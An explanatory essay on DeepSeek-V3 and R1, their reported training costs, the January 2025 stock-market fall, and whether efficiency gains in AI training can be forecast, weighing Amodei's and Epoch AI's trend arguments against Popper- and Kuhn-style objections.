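# Can efficiency shifts such as DeepSeek's low-cost training be anticipated, and what do they mean for AI forecasts?

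## DeepSeek's releases and the forecasts they seemed to upset

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds it. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, that came close to the best American models on many tests. It reported a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training his company's foundation models cost much more than $100 million. Many forecasts of AI progress were based on growth in computing power and in spending on it. A cheap model of this quality raised the question of whether those forecasts had missed something, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

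### From a paper in December to a market fall in January

DeepSeek put V3's weights, or parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), online on 25 December 2024 with no documentation. A day later DeepSeek (2024) announced the model and published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company claimed that V3 performed comparably to two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips and an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

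The number was public a month before the stock market reacted to it, and people in the field noticed it at the time. On the day the report came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the cost was by far its most interesting detail. He noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model, to train on a similar amount of text. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an early commentary in the newsletter The Batch, inferred that if a model at GPT-4o's level now cost around $5 million, and others could replicate the result, many more teams could afford to compete.

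R1 came out on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) described it as on par with o1, the OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and released it free under a licence that allows commercial use. For paid access, VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* lists prices of $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much.

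By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, and investors were selling AI stocks. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers want, closed just under 17% down. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters, put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and the Philadelphia index of chipmakers 9.2%. Electricity companies fell further, with Vistra losing 28.3% and Constellation Energy 20.8%. Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion in total, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

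The selling was heaviest among firms that supply chips and electricity for AI. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), a review for the research firm Morningstar, found that Apple and Meta rose that day and that large American companies with low valuations gained 1.69% as a group.

### Compute, curves and efficiency gains

Some of the confusion that followed came from mixing up training and inference, which researchers treat separately. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody asks a question. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was the cost of training, and its $2.19 per million tokens was a price for inference.

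With a given set of methods and data, a model trained with more compute generally performs better, and the scaling curve describes this relation between compute and performance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates the curve with made-up round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote in the days after the market fall. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points.

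An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method or better data cuts the compute needed for the same capability. With a 2x gain, the 40% result costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% result costs $50 million instead of $100 million. On a graph of capability against compute, the whole curve shifts to the left.

A developer can instead spend the same $10 million and get a better model. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain accumulated since some reference date. After a 2x gain, $10 million buys as much effective compute as $20 million would have bought before, and on Amodei's curve the score rises from 40% to about 46% (20 points times the base-10 logarithm of 2). Much of the argument about DeepSeek depends on whether developers will use such a gain to halve their spending or to improve their models.

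Gains multiply, so a developer that makes two 2x gains in one year needs a quarter of the compute. The average yearly gain across the field is the efficiency trend, which many researchers call algorithmic progress. Amodei attributes the trend to every leading company regularly finding small gains of around 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x. An efficiency shift is a single gain large enough to stand out from the yearly average, and whether V3 was one is disputed.

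Dollars can stand in for compute only while the price of an operation stays constant, and Amodei counts new generations of chips among the things that shift his curve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts only better algorithms and data. The narrower definition suits this case because DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the American government banned exports of its stronger ones, so better hardware than the Americans had cannot explain the low cost. The curve may also shift unevenly. Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, and a single figure for the efficiency gain is then accurate for only one size of run.

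### Spending more, moving the curve, changing what is scaled

Amodei distinguishes three ways in which models improve, and the distinction helps explain what happened that winter. First, a developer can spend more and move further along an existing curve. This was the main source of improvement from 2020 to 2023, as companies trained models on ever larger amounts of internet text (pre-training). Second, a developer can find an efficiency gain that shifts the curve. Third, the field can change what it scales up, which is a paradigm shift.

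V3 reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token, 37 billion of 671 billion, or about 5.5%. It also shrinks the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* puts V3's training compute at roughly a tenth of what comparable models had used, for performance on par with Llama 3 405B or better.

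Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* describes R1's architecture as identical to V3's. DeepSeek added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in text before it answers. OpenAI had made this approach public in September 2024 with o1-preview.

The cleanest demonstration in DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is a related model, R1-Zero. The researchers took the V3 base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple rule rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and for keeping to the required format. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, then adjusted the model to make above-average attempts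 more likely and below-average ones less likely. They did not show the model any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score on the AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

It is hard to describe a jump like that as a cost reduction on the old curve, because the network and the pre-training were the same. Amodei argues that reasoning training has its own curve and that everyone was near the bottom of it, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong pre-trained model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He considers R1 much less interesting as engineering than V3, and essentially a replication of o1. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of what it had spent on V3, according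 to a Reuters article carried by CTV News in September 2025.

The two models overlap a little. Before releasing V3, DeepSeek used distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, to give it reasoning skills from an R1-series model, so V3's published scores partly reflect reasoning training. Epoch AI also counts reasoning models as part of the same software progress as better architectures and cleaner data. Still, the record of past efficiency gains is some help in predicting the next one, but much less help in predicting progress from a kind of training that nobody has scaled yet.

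In public debate, "DeepSeek" usually meant both V3 and R1 at once. McKenna (2025), in the Fortune article *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, compared a cost of under $6 million with what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1, then described a model that matched o1. The cost was for V3, but the model that matched o1 was R1. Carew and colleagues gave V3's launch date as 10 January, two weeks after DeepSeek had announced it, which made the events look more sudden than they were. Lovely, a freelance journalist, sums up the popular story as a small Chinese company matching billion-dollar American models for mere millions. The headline figure holds even for both models combined, since DeepSeek's own numbers put the two training runs at about $5.9 million. But that total combines a cheaper way of doing something familiar, in V3, with an early and still inexpensive stage of something new, in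 R1. A reader who took it for a single breakthrough would have the wrong expectations about what would happen next.

### Four forecasts that one event can pull apart

People who called the forecasts refuted also had different forecasts in mind. One kind concerns the cost of the largest training runs, which Amodei expected to keep rising into the tens of billions of dollars. Another concerns the cost of a fixed capability, such as matching GPT-4o a year or two after its release. On the inference side, that cost had been falling quickly for years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A third kind concerns the total demand for chips and power, for both training and inference, across all companies. A fourth concerns the date of a capability, the year in which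 some system first does what none can do yet. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and he held that DeepSeek's releases did not change that date.

V3 is direct evidence about the cost of reaching a fixed capability. Applying it to the others requires an assumption about what developers do with the money they save. For example, a developer on Amodei's illustrative curve might plan to spend $100 million to reach 60%, then find a 2x efficiency gain.

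| Forecast | The developer still spends $100 million | The developer cuts spending to $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | As planned | Half the plan |
| Cost of reaching 60% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chips and power for training | As planned | Half the plan |
| Date of a score above 60% | Earlier | As planned |

Only the cost of reaching 60% is the same in both columns. Investors on 27 January were betting on the right-hand column. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek could mean less demand for chips, new power plants and large data centres. Hansen and Alpert reported that Brian Colello of Morningstar doubted the big buyers would pause their plans, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Amodei clearly expected the left-hand outcome, arguing that a more capable model is worth so much that companies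 put any saving back into training a better one.

The table leaves out inference. V3's design makes each token cheaper to produce, but a reasoning model like R1 may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, so the compute used per answer can rise even as the price per token falls.

How much a forecast should change also depends on its existing assumptions. Forecasters who had projected only physical compute, without allowing for better methods, had reason after V3 to expect future capabilities sooner, but those who had already assumed, as Amodei did, that costs fall about fourfold a year had little reason to change anything. Neither group had reason to expect capabilities later, because a given budget goes further when models are cheaper. A fall in the price of a capability can invalidate a forecast of chip sales while leaving a forecast of rapid progress unchanged or even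 strengthening it.

There are three views on whether anyone could have expected the fall. The first, from Amodei, is that V3 was an expected point on a cost curve that had been falling for years, and that forecasts that included the curve need no revision. The second is that nobody can foresee such shifts, because their size and timing depend on discoveries not yet made. The third is that the efficiency trend exists and is fast, but researchers understand it too poorly to extend it with confidence, given that the estimates Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

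## The view that DeepSeek was on the expected cost curve

Amodei's essay, which was out by 29 January 2025, is the best-known statement of the view that V3 was on trend. Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion in its essay on algorithmic progress and spending, which describes V3 as one more example of a long, well-documented trend.

Amodei had a stake in the answer. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote that his main goal was to defend American export controls on chips to China. The claim that V3 was on trend helps that case, because if everyone is on the same curve, the company with the most chips still ends up with the best model. Restricting China's supply would look rather pointless if DeepSeek had beaten the curve with a modest stock of chips. Data Center Dynamics also pointed out that Anthropic was itself seeking gigawatt data centres, which would be hard to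 justify if cheap training made them unnecessary. These interests don't make his arithmetic wrong, and he conceded that V3 was a real innovation and took DeepSeek's stated cost at face value. However, his arithmetic relies on a figure that only Anthropic knows.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote and that cost "a few $10M's to train". He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4x a year. That is a drop of 2.8x (4^0.75) over 9 months and 4x over 12 months, so he expected a new model exactly as good as Sonnet to cost 3 to 4 times less.

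He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that Sonnet's methods could have produced a model of V3's quality with half of Sonnet's compute. He thought this estimate was generous to DeepSeek. The two factors multiply, so by the end of January 2025 a model like V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet.

Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost. If DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million was on trend, at one-eighth of Sonnet's cost, then Sonnet cost about $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost only $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and DeepSeek was somewhat behind the trend. This is why Amodei described DeepSeek as "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

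The conclusion depends on the assumed rate of improvement. The 4x rate is a guess, and it includes gains from better hardware, which DeepSeek did not get from its export-limited chips. Epoch AI estimates about 3x a year for pre-training alone. At that rate, the expected ratio over 12 months is 6x and Sonnet's implied cost is $33 million, which still fits. Amodei also cites a 2020 paper by his own team that put the gain from algorithms at about 1.68x a year, though he thinks progress has sped up a lot since. At 1.68x, the implied cost is only $19 million, and V3 begins to look cheaper than the trend implies.

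The assumed time gap is also a little off. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the two training runs were 7 to 10 months apart, as Amodei says elsewhere in the essay. With that gap and his 4x rate, the expected ratio is 4.5x to 6.3x and Sonnet's implied cost is $25 million to $35 million, which still fits "a few tens of millions." The calculation holds up under most reasonable changes, partly because that phrase covers such a wide range.

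Amodei also compares prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about a tenth as much. V3 was a smaller step. But prices are weak evidence about training costs because they include the seller's profit. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between R1's price and o1's to OpenAI's markup.

DeepSeek's own history supports the view better. Epoch AI noted that the company had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024. For example, multi-head latent attention, which shrinks V3's KV cache, had already appeared in the V2 paper. Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports* likewise points to excellent engineering and incremental improvements to the company's mixture-of-experts design. Someone who had followed DeepSeek's papers could have anticipated much of V3.

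Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. At 3x or 4x a year, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in six months. If the guess is right, a leading American company could have trained a model like V3 at the end of 2024 with roughly 50% to 60% of the compute that DeepSeek used.

### Llama 3.1 gives a different answer

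Epoch AI's essay compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rather than with Sonnet. This comparison is easier to check because Meta published its figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the 405B model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, roughly a twelfth as much. That is close to the ratio Willison noticed in chip hours, of which the Llama model used 11 times as many as V3.

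Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, five months before V3. A trend of 3x a year would produce a 1.6x gain in five months, and a trend of 4x a year would produce 1.8x. The actual gap was 11x, which would take about 26 months at 3x a year or about 21 months at 4x. Epoch AI described V3 as not highly unusual in the same passage where it put the gap at about tenfold, but it did not calculate how long its own trend would take to produce a gap that large.

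One reading is that V3 was well ahead of the trend. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter analysis, called V3 extremely good for its compute next to peer models, probably including some closed ones. Willison's post also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that this level of capability was supposed to need clusters of nearly 16,000 chips, while DeepSeek used 2,048. So even if V3 was on the cost curve, at least one very well-informed person had not expected it.

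The other reading is that Llama was an inefficient baseline. By a common rule, training compute is 6 times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, 10.9 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3, so almost the entire gap in compute comes from Meta's decision to build a dense model. Meta wrote that it chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to maximise training stability, and the paper it cited for the alternative dates from 2017. It also reported that the architecture hardly differed from that of the 2023 Llama models. At 4x a year, a gap of this size represents about 21 months of progress, and 21 months before V3 was March 2023. One could therefore say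 that DeepSeek beat the methods of early 2023 by about the expected amount.

I think this second reading is partly right. Meta used much more compute in exchange for a less risky training run. But its researchers also reported using better data than for the earlier Llamas, which counts as an efficiency gain, and they calculated that 405 billion parameters was about the right size for their budget. Also, using fewer parameters per token does not by itself make a model as good as a dense one eleven times larger.

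Llama's inefficiency also explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, Llama's 30.84 million chip hours come to about $62 million. If Sonnet cost $45 million, comparing DeepSeek with Llama instead of Sonnet raises the actual cost ratio only from 8x to 11x. The expected ratio falls much more, from 8x to 1.8x, because Amodei allows for up to a year of falling costs and a 2x discount for quality, while the Llama comparison includes only five months and no discount. The table shows the effect of each assumption, with "a few $10M's" meaning anything from $20 million to $50 million.

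| Comparator | Months allowed | Quality of V3 | Expected at 3x a year | Expected at 4x a year | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 2x weaker | 6x | 8x | 3.6x to 9x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | Equal | 3x | 4x | 3.6x to 9x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | Equal | 1.6x | 1.8x | 11x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | Equal | 3x | 4x | 11x |

The last row uses a full year because months can pass between training a model and releasing it, so release dates only roughly indicate when a model was trained. Even then, V3 is about three times cheaper than the trend implies. V3 was therefore plausibly on trend when compared with a closed American model, but clearly ahead of the trend when compared with the best-documented open one. People who could see only published training figures had more reason to be surprised than people who worked at Anthropic.

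### How good V3 was

The first two rows of the table differ only in the 2x discount for quality, which changes the verdict for much of the range. Epoch AI has since scored these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*, the model's profile page, lists a score of 132, compared with 133 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists 130 for the original June 2024 version of Sonnet and 128 for both Llama and GPT-4o.

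Amodei's dates point to the June version of Sonnet, and V3 scores slightly above it. Index points do not convert directly into compute, but these scores give little support to a 2x shortfall. Without that 2x discount, V3 is on a 4x trend over 12 months only if Sonnet cost about $22 million. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 cost half what the trend implied, which is better than "on-trend at best", though not revolutionary. The scores also make the comparison with Llama count further against the view, since V3 was both stronger and cheaper.

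A different index supports Amodei. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. V3 matches Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model 9.8 months older, which is the largest lag of any open model in the chart.

The indexes can disagree because V3's performance was uneven across tasks. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, Epoch AI lists 65% for V3 and 57% for the October Sonnet. On SimpleBench, which Epoch classifies as conceptual reasoning, V3 scores 19% and Sonnet 41%. Amodei said Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, and he admitted that a single position on a scaling curve is a crude average. His 2x discount would be too large for someone who mainly wants mathematics and might be too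 small for someone who wants general reasoning.

Calling DeepSeek "on trend" is therefore meaningful only with a specified comparator, yearly rate and measure of capability. Amodei specified the first two and gave a rough personal estimate of capability. Epoch AI's comparator and rate are consistent only if Llama's methods were more than a year out of date.

### Many small gains and a rare large one

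Amodei's view allows for uneven progress, since his yearly average combines many gains of about 1.2x with some of 2x and a rare 10x. Eight gains of 1.2x, which multiply to 4.3x, or two gains of 2x equal roughly a year's progress at his rate. A single 10x gain equals about 20 months of progress.

Because gains vary so much in size, a company can run well ahead of the average for a while even if nothing has changed in the field. Even the 11x gap with Llama doesn't require one large breakthrough, since three gains of 2x and two of 1.2x multiply to 11.5x. Amodei credits V3 with particularly innovative work on the KV cache and the mixture-of-experts design, though he doesn't say how much each contributed. A company may also collect improvements for a year and publish them together with a model, so a series of steps looks like one jump to outsiders.

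This makes the view more realistic but harder to test. Amodei offers no data on how often each size of gain occurs. If a rare 10x gain is always possible, the view can treat an 8x saving as normal and an 11x saving in five months as a period of unusually fast progress. No single model could count as evidence against the view, because that would require the average to stay well away from 4x for a long time.

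*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post whose author admits to not being an expert, disputes the average itself. The author does not believe Epoch AI's or Amodei's claim that training efficiency has improved exponentially. The post counts only the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and perhaps another 10x since 2018 as improvements to the learning algorithm itself. A rate of 4x a year would compound to about 4,000x over six years, so nearly all of the rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as data and hardware. If the author is right, V3 was not on a steady curve because no such curve existed.

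### The surprise was who got there first

According to Amodei, V3 was new only in that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected cost reduction, which he wrote mattered geopolitically. He expected American companies to follow soon through their own progress along the same trend, not by copying DeepSeek.

A forecast of average cost across the field can be correct without predicting which company will reach a given point first. Amodei did not find it very mysterious that DeepSeek got there first. He called its engineers very talented and guessed that its reported stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He suspected that much of the attention R1 attracted came from its interface, which showed users the model's reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer.

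American companies do not usually publish what their models cost to train, so they may already have had equally efficient methods when DeepSeek demonstrated its savings with V3. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-month lag suggests that they did, but Epoch AI made it by comparing V3 with the models those companies had released, without knowing what those models had cost to train.

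## The view that efficiency shifts cannot be foreseen

Amodei made his case after the event, using a training cost that only Anthropic knew. Forecasters working beforehand from public information were in a much worse position. Some people conclude that nobody could have foreseen the shift, because the size and timing of an efficiency shift depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. They can point to investors' surprise, an old philosophical argument about predicting knowledge, and DeepSeek's shortage of chips.

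### Investors' surprise

Investors had strong financial reasons to forecast chip and power demand correctly. If V3 had been an expected step in a known trend, share prices should already have reflected it. Instead, on 27 January, the selling spread to companies several steps removed from language models. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Shows How Badly Energy Industry Needs AI for Growth* (2025) reported that shares in Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, fell by as much as 13% that morning. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that models the AI industry on biological evolution, classes DeepSeek's release as a "punctuation event", a sudden break in a stable period. According to the preprint, the assumption that leading AI required massive American-controlled computing collapsed "within a single news cycle".

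Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, interprets the fall in share prices as a reaction to news about how much computing it takes to produce AI. Consistent with this, a world index of chip companies lost 12.0% between the market closes of 24 and 27 January, while Amazon and Meta, both large buyers of chips, rose by 0.2% and 1.9%.

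A preliminary study by Zhao (2025), *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compares share returns from 21 to 28 January with the returns that a standard pricing model predicts. AI providers and their hardware suppliers did 4.6% worse than predicted. American companies that had discussed generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, and so were likely to use it, gained about 1.2% relative to companies that had not. This difference between sellers and likely users suggests that investors had learned AI was cheaper than they had thought, rather than panicked blindly.

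Investors could have learned about DeepSeek's low training costs a month before chip stocks fell. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, pointed out on the day of the fall that DeepSeek had published the figures with V3 over Christmas. Amodei wrote that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago", and that Anthropic did notice. If share prices absorbed public information immediately, chip stocks should have fallen in the last days of December. On this account, we can learn from the date of the fall when investors started paying attention, but little about whether anyone could have foreseen the technology.

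Decent evidence suggests that investors were not paying attention. Taboga notes that prices moved mainly after figures on the app's adoption and outside analyses had circulated. Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on 20 January, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. In a placebo test on the six trading days before R1's release, Zhao found no significant difference between likely users of AI and other companies. V3's cost had been public for two weeks when that period began, so investors do not seem to have been slowly digesting it. However, this test concerns users of AI. The direct test would be how chip stocks moved just after 26 December, but Taboga's figures begin on 24 January.

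In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model close to the best American ones, and Taboga found that markets reacted almost at once. Investors were presumably watching Chinese laboratories closely by then, which makes it more plausible that the delay in 2025 came from not watching. The S&P 500 lost 1.5%, as it had in the DeepSeek episode. K3 was priced like a leading model, with no claim of unusually cheap training, and this time Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell 35.1%. Taboga warns against attributing these losses to the releases alone, since both periods were during an earnings season and the second overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

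Some of the selling was probably a mistake. Chirag Dekate, a Gartner analyst who had read DeepSeek's paper, called it a "momentous overreaction" while it was still going on, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reports that Nvidia rose around 8% the next day. That recovered about two-fifths of the loss. A retrospective in Insurance Journal (2026) describes investors' concern fading over the following weeks. But the gains among likely users of AI did not reverse during the month after Zhao's main window, so investors did not undo all of their initial reaction.

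Inattention still can't explain the whole episode. R1 and the app's popularity were new in January, so investors were reacting partly to fresh information. More importantly, inattention explains why they reacted in January rather than December, but not whether anyone expected V3 before December. Thompson follows the industry for a living and knew DeepSeek's earlier work, yet he wrote that its low costs were "a big surprise for me as well". Researchers at leading American companies told Lovely that the results were within the range they expected from ordinary progress, and one said that "nothing about it is unexpected", but they made these claims after the event, when it is easy to do so.

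A share price reflects what investors believe, and investors can miss something that was knowable. Thompson gives an example from 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than American officials had thought possible. The officials responded by greatly expanding the chip ban. Thompson was not surprised, because the manufacturer had made a similar chip a year earlier and he had written about it. The market fall of January 2025 is therefore good evidence that most investors had not foreseen cheap models of this quality, but it does little to show that nobody could have.

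### Popper, Kuhn and Moore's law

The philosophical argument would hold even if every investor had read the V3 report on the day it came out. Karl Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher of science, set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future. The core of it is short:

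1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, and it is especially plausible for AI, where a new method can change what a model costs. The second needs more defence. Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a forecaster could work out the content of next year's discovery, the discovery would already have been made. He claimed that this limit applies to any predictor, human or machine, because none can work out its own future results before reaching them.

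One of V3's main savings comes from multi-head latent attention. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, describes how the method began. A young researcher who had been summarising how attention mechanisms had evolved "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. The result needed only 5% to 13% of the memory that the usual design required. Another AI researcher told the interviewer that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the planning stage for lack of confidence. To predict this saving in 2023, a forecaster would have needed to think of the method, know that it worked, and guess that a little-known company would back it.

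But a forecaster of AI costs may not need to know any of that. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers stayed near that pace for decades, using manufacturing methods that Moore could not have described. Amodei likewise predicts a rate of improvement, 4x a year, without predicting the inventions behind it. His forecast requires only that many researchers keep looking for savings and keep finding them about as often as before.

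Popper's argument does not rule this out. He wrote in the same preface that he had not refuted every kind of social prediction, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under given conditions. Later in the book, he objects to extending a trend because, unlike a universal law, it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which might continue for hundreds or thousands of years and then change within a decade. So he would presumably have asked which conditions keep AI's efficiency trend going, and what would happen if they changed.

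Liang made a similar complaint about Chinese companies. He told the interviewer that they were used to Moore's law "falling out of the sky" and to waiting 18 months for better hardware and software, and that they now treated the scaling of language models the same way. He said generations of engineers, mostly in the West, had worked to create that progress. If he is right, a forecast of 3x or 4x a year rests on the unstated assumption that companies will keep paying for the research.

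Even if the rate holds, a forecaster can't use it to predict several things that were very important in January 2025. One is where an efficiency gain will come from. For an official deciding whether to restrict chip exports, what mattered most about V3 was that a Chinese company had made it.

An average rate of improvement also doesn't show when the gains will come. Imagine two fields in which costs fall 16x over two years, or 4x a year on average. In the first, costs halve every six months. In the second, they stay flat for 23 months and then fall 16x at once. A forecast of 4x a year is right for both fields after two years, but after one year it is wrong by a factor of four for the second. The long-run average is therefore little help to an investor who has to decide in that first year whether to fund a power station.

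The kind of shift is even harder to foresee, and here Thomas Kuhn's work is more useful than Popper's. Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of shared achievements that determines which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. A new paradigm changes both, so scientists cannot simply judge the new work by the old standards.

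Amodei's "paradigm" is more modest, a change in what developers scale up, but it can cause the same trouble for a forecaster. A forecaster in early 2024 might have tracked how much pre-training compute a model needed to reach a given quality. R1-Zero's AIME mathematics score rose about fivefold, but it used the same pre-trained network as V3. The forecaster's chart would have been accurate, yet it would have shown no improvement and missed a major advance.

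But Kuhn's argument only partly fits this case. The AIME worked well as a test both before and after reasoning training, and only the old account of what goes into a good score became incomplete. The argument is also weaker for DeepSeek in particular, because OpenAI had shown o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1. Reasoning training would have been difficult to foresee before then, but by October it was much easier to foresee that some competitor would copy it. V3 looks like what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve one puzzle after another within a framework they all accept. If any of these developments was unforeseeable in Kuhn's sense, it was OpenAI's, which did not crash the market.

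Developers seem able to identify the next problem without knowing how to solve it. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* presents selected answers that Liang reportedly gave to investors in 2026, though he has not confirmed the recording. He said the next problem to solve was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends, and admitted that nobody had yet found a method that really worked. He compared such exploratory research to a "lucky dip" that anyone can reach into, and could not say whether talent or something else determined who pulled out what. If the transcript is genuine, Liang, whose company is famous for efficiency shifts, thinks he can say where one is needed but not when it will arrive or who will find it.

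### Whether a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient

Moore's law was a trend among companies that mostly faced the same conditions. DeepSeek worked under export controls that its American competitors did not face, so a trend measured on those competitors might not apply to it. The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) gives the best-known version of the argument: "Scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well. Engineers in China knew they could not simply add more of the most advanced chips, so they put their effort into training models efficiently.

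Brookings was arguing that the controls were backfiring, and did not discuss forecasting. But its argument implies that if forecasters estimate the efficiency trend from companies with little need to economize, they will underestimate how much a company can economize when it must.

Thompson offers the most concrete support for this view. DeepSeek's H800 chips exchange data more slowly than the H100s available to American companies. To compensate, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which required writing in a low-level language beneath Nvidia's usual software. Thompson argued that DeepSeek's design choices "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s the company would probably have used a bigger cluster and skipped much of the optimisation.

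This argument is persuasive about why DeepSeek did that particular work, but less so about the efficiency trend. Setting aside 15% of a chip to handle slow connections compensates for a hardware limitation without reducing the number of operations a model needs. The mixture-of-experts design reduced V3's training compute so much, and it would save operations on any chip. The two are linked, since a mixture of experts normally requires a lot of communication and might have been impractical on H800s without the workaround. Still, American companies had the same reason to want fewer operations per token.

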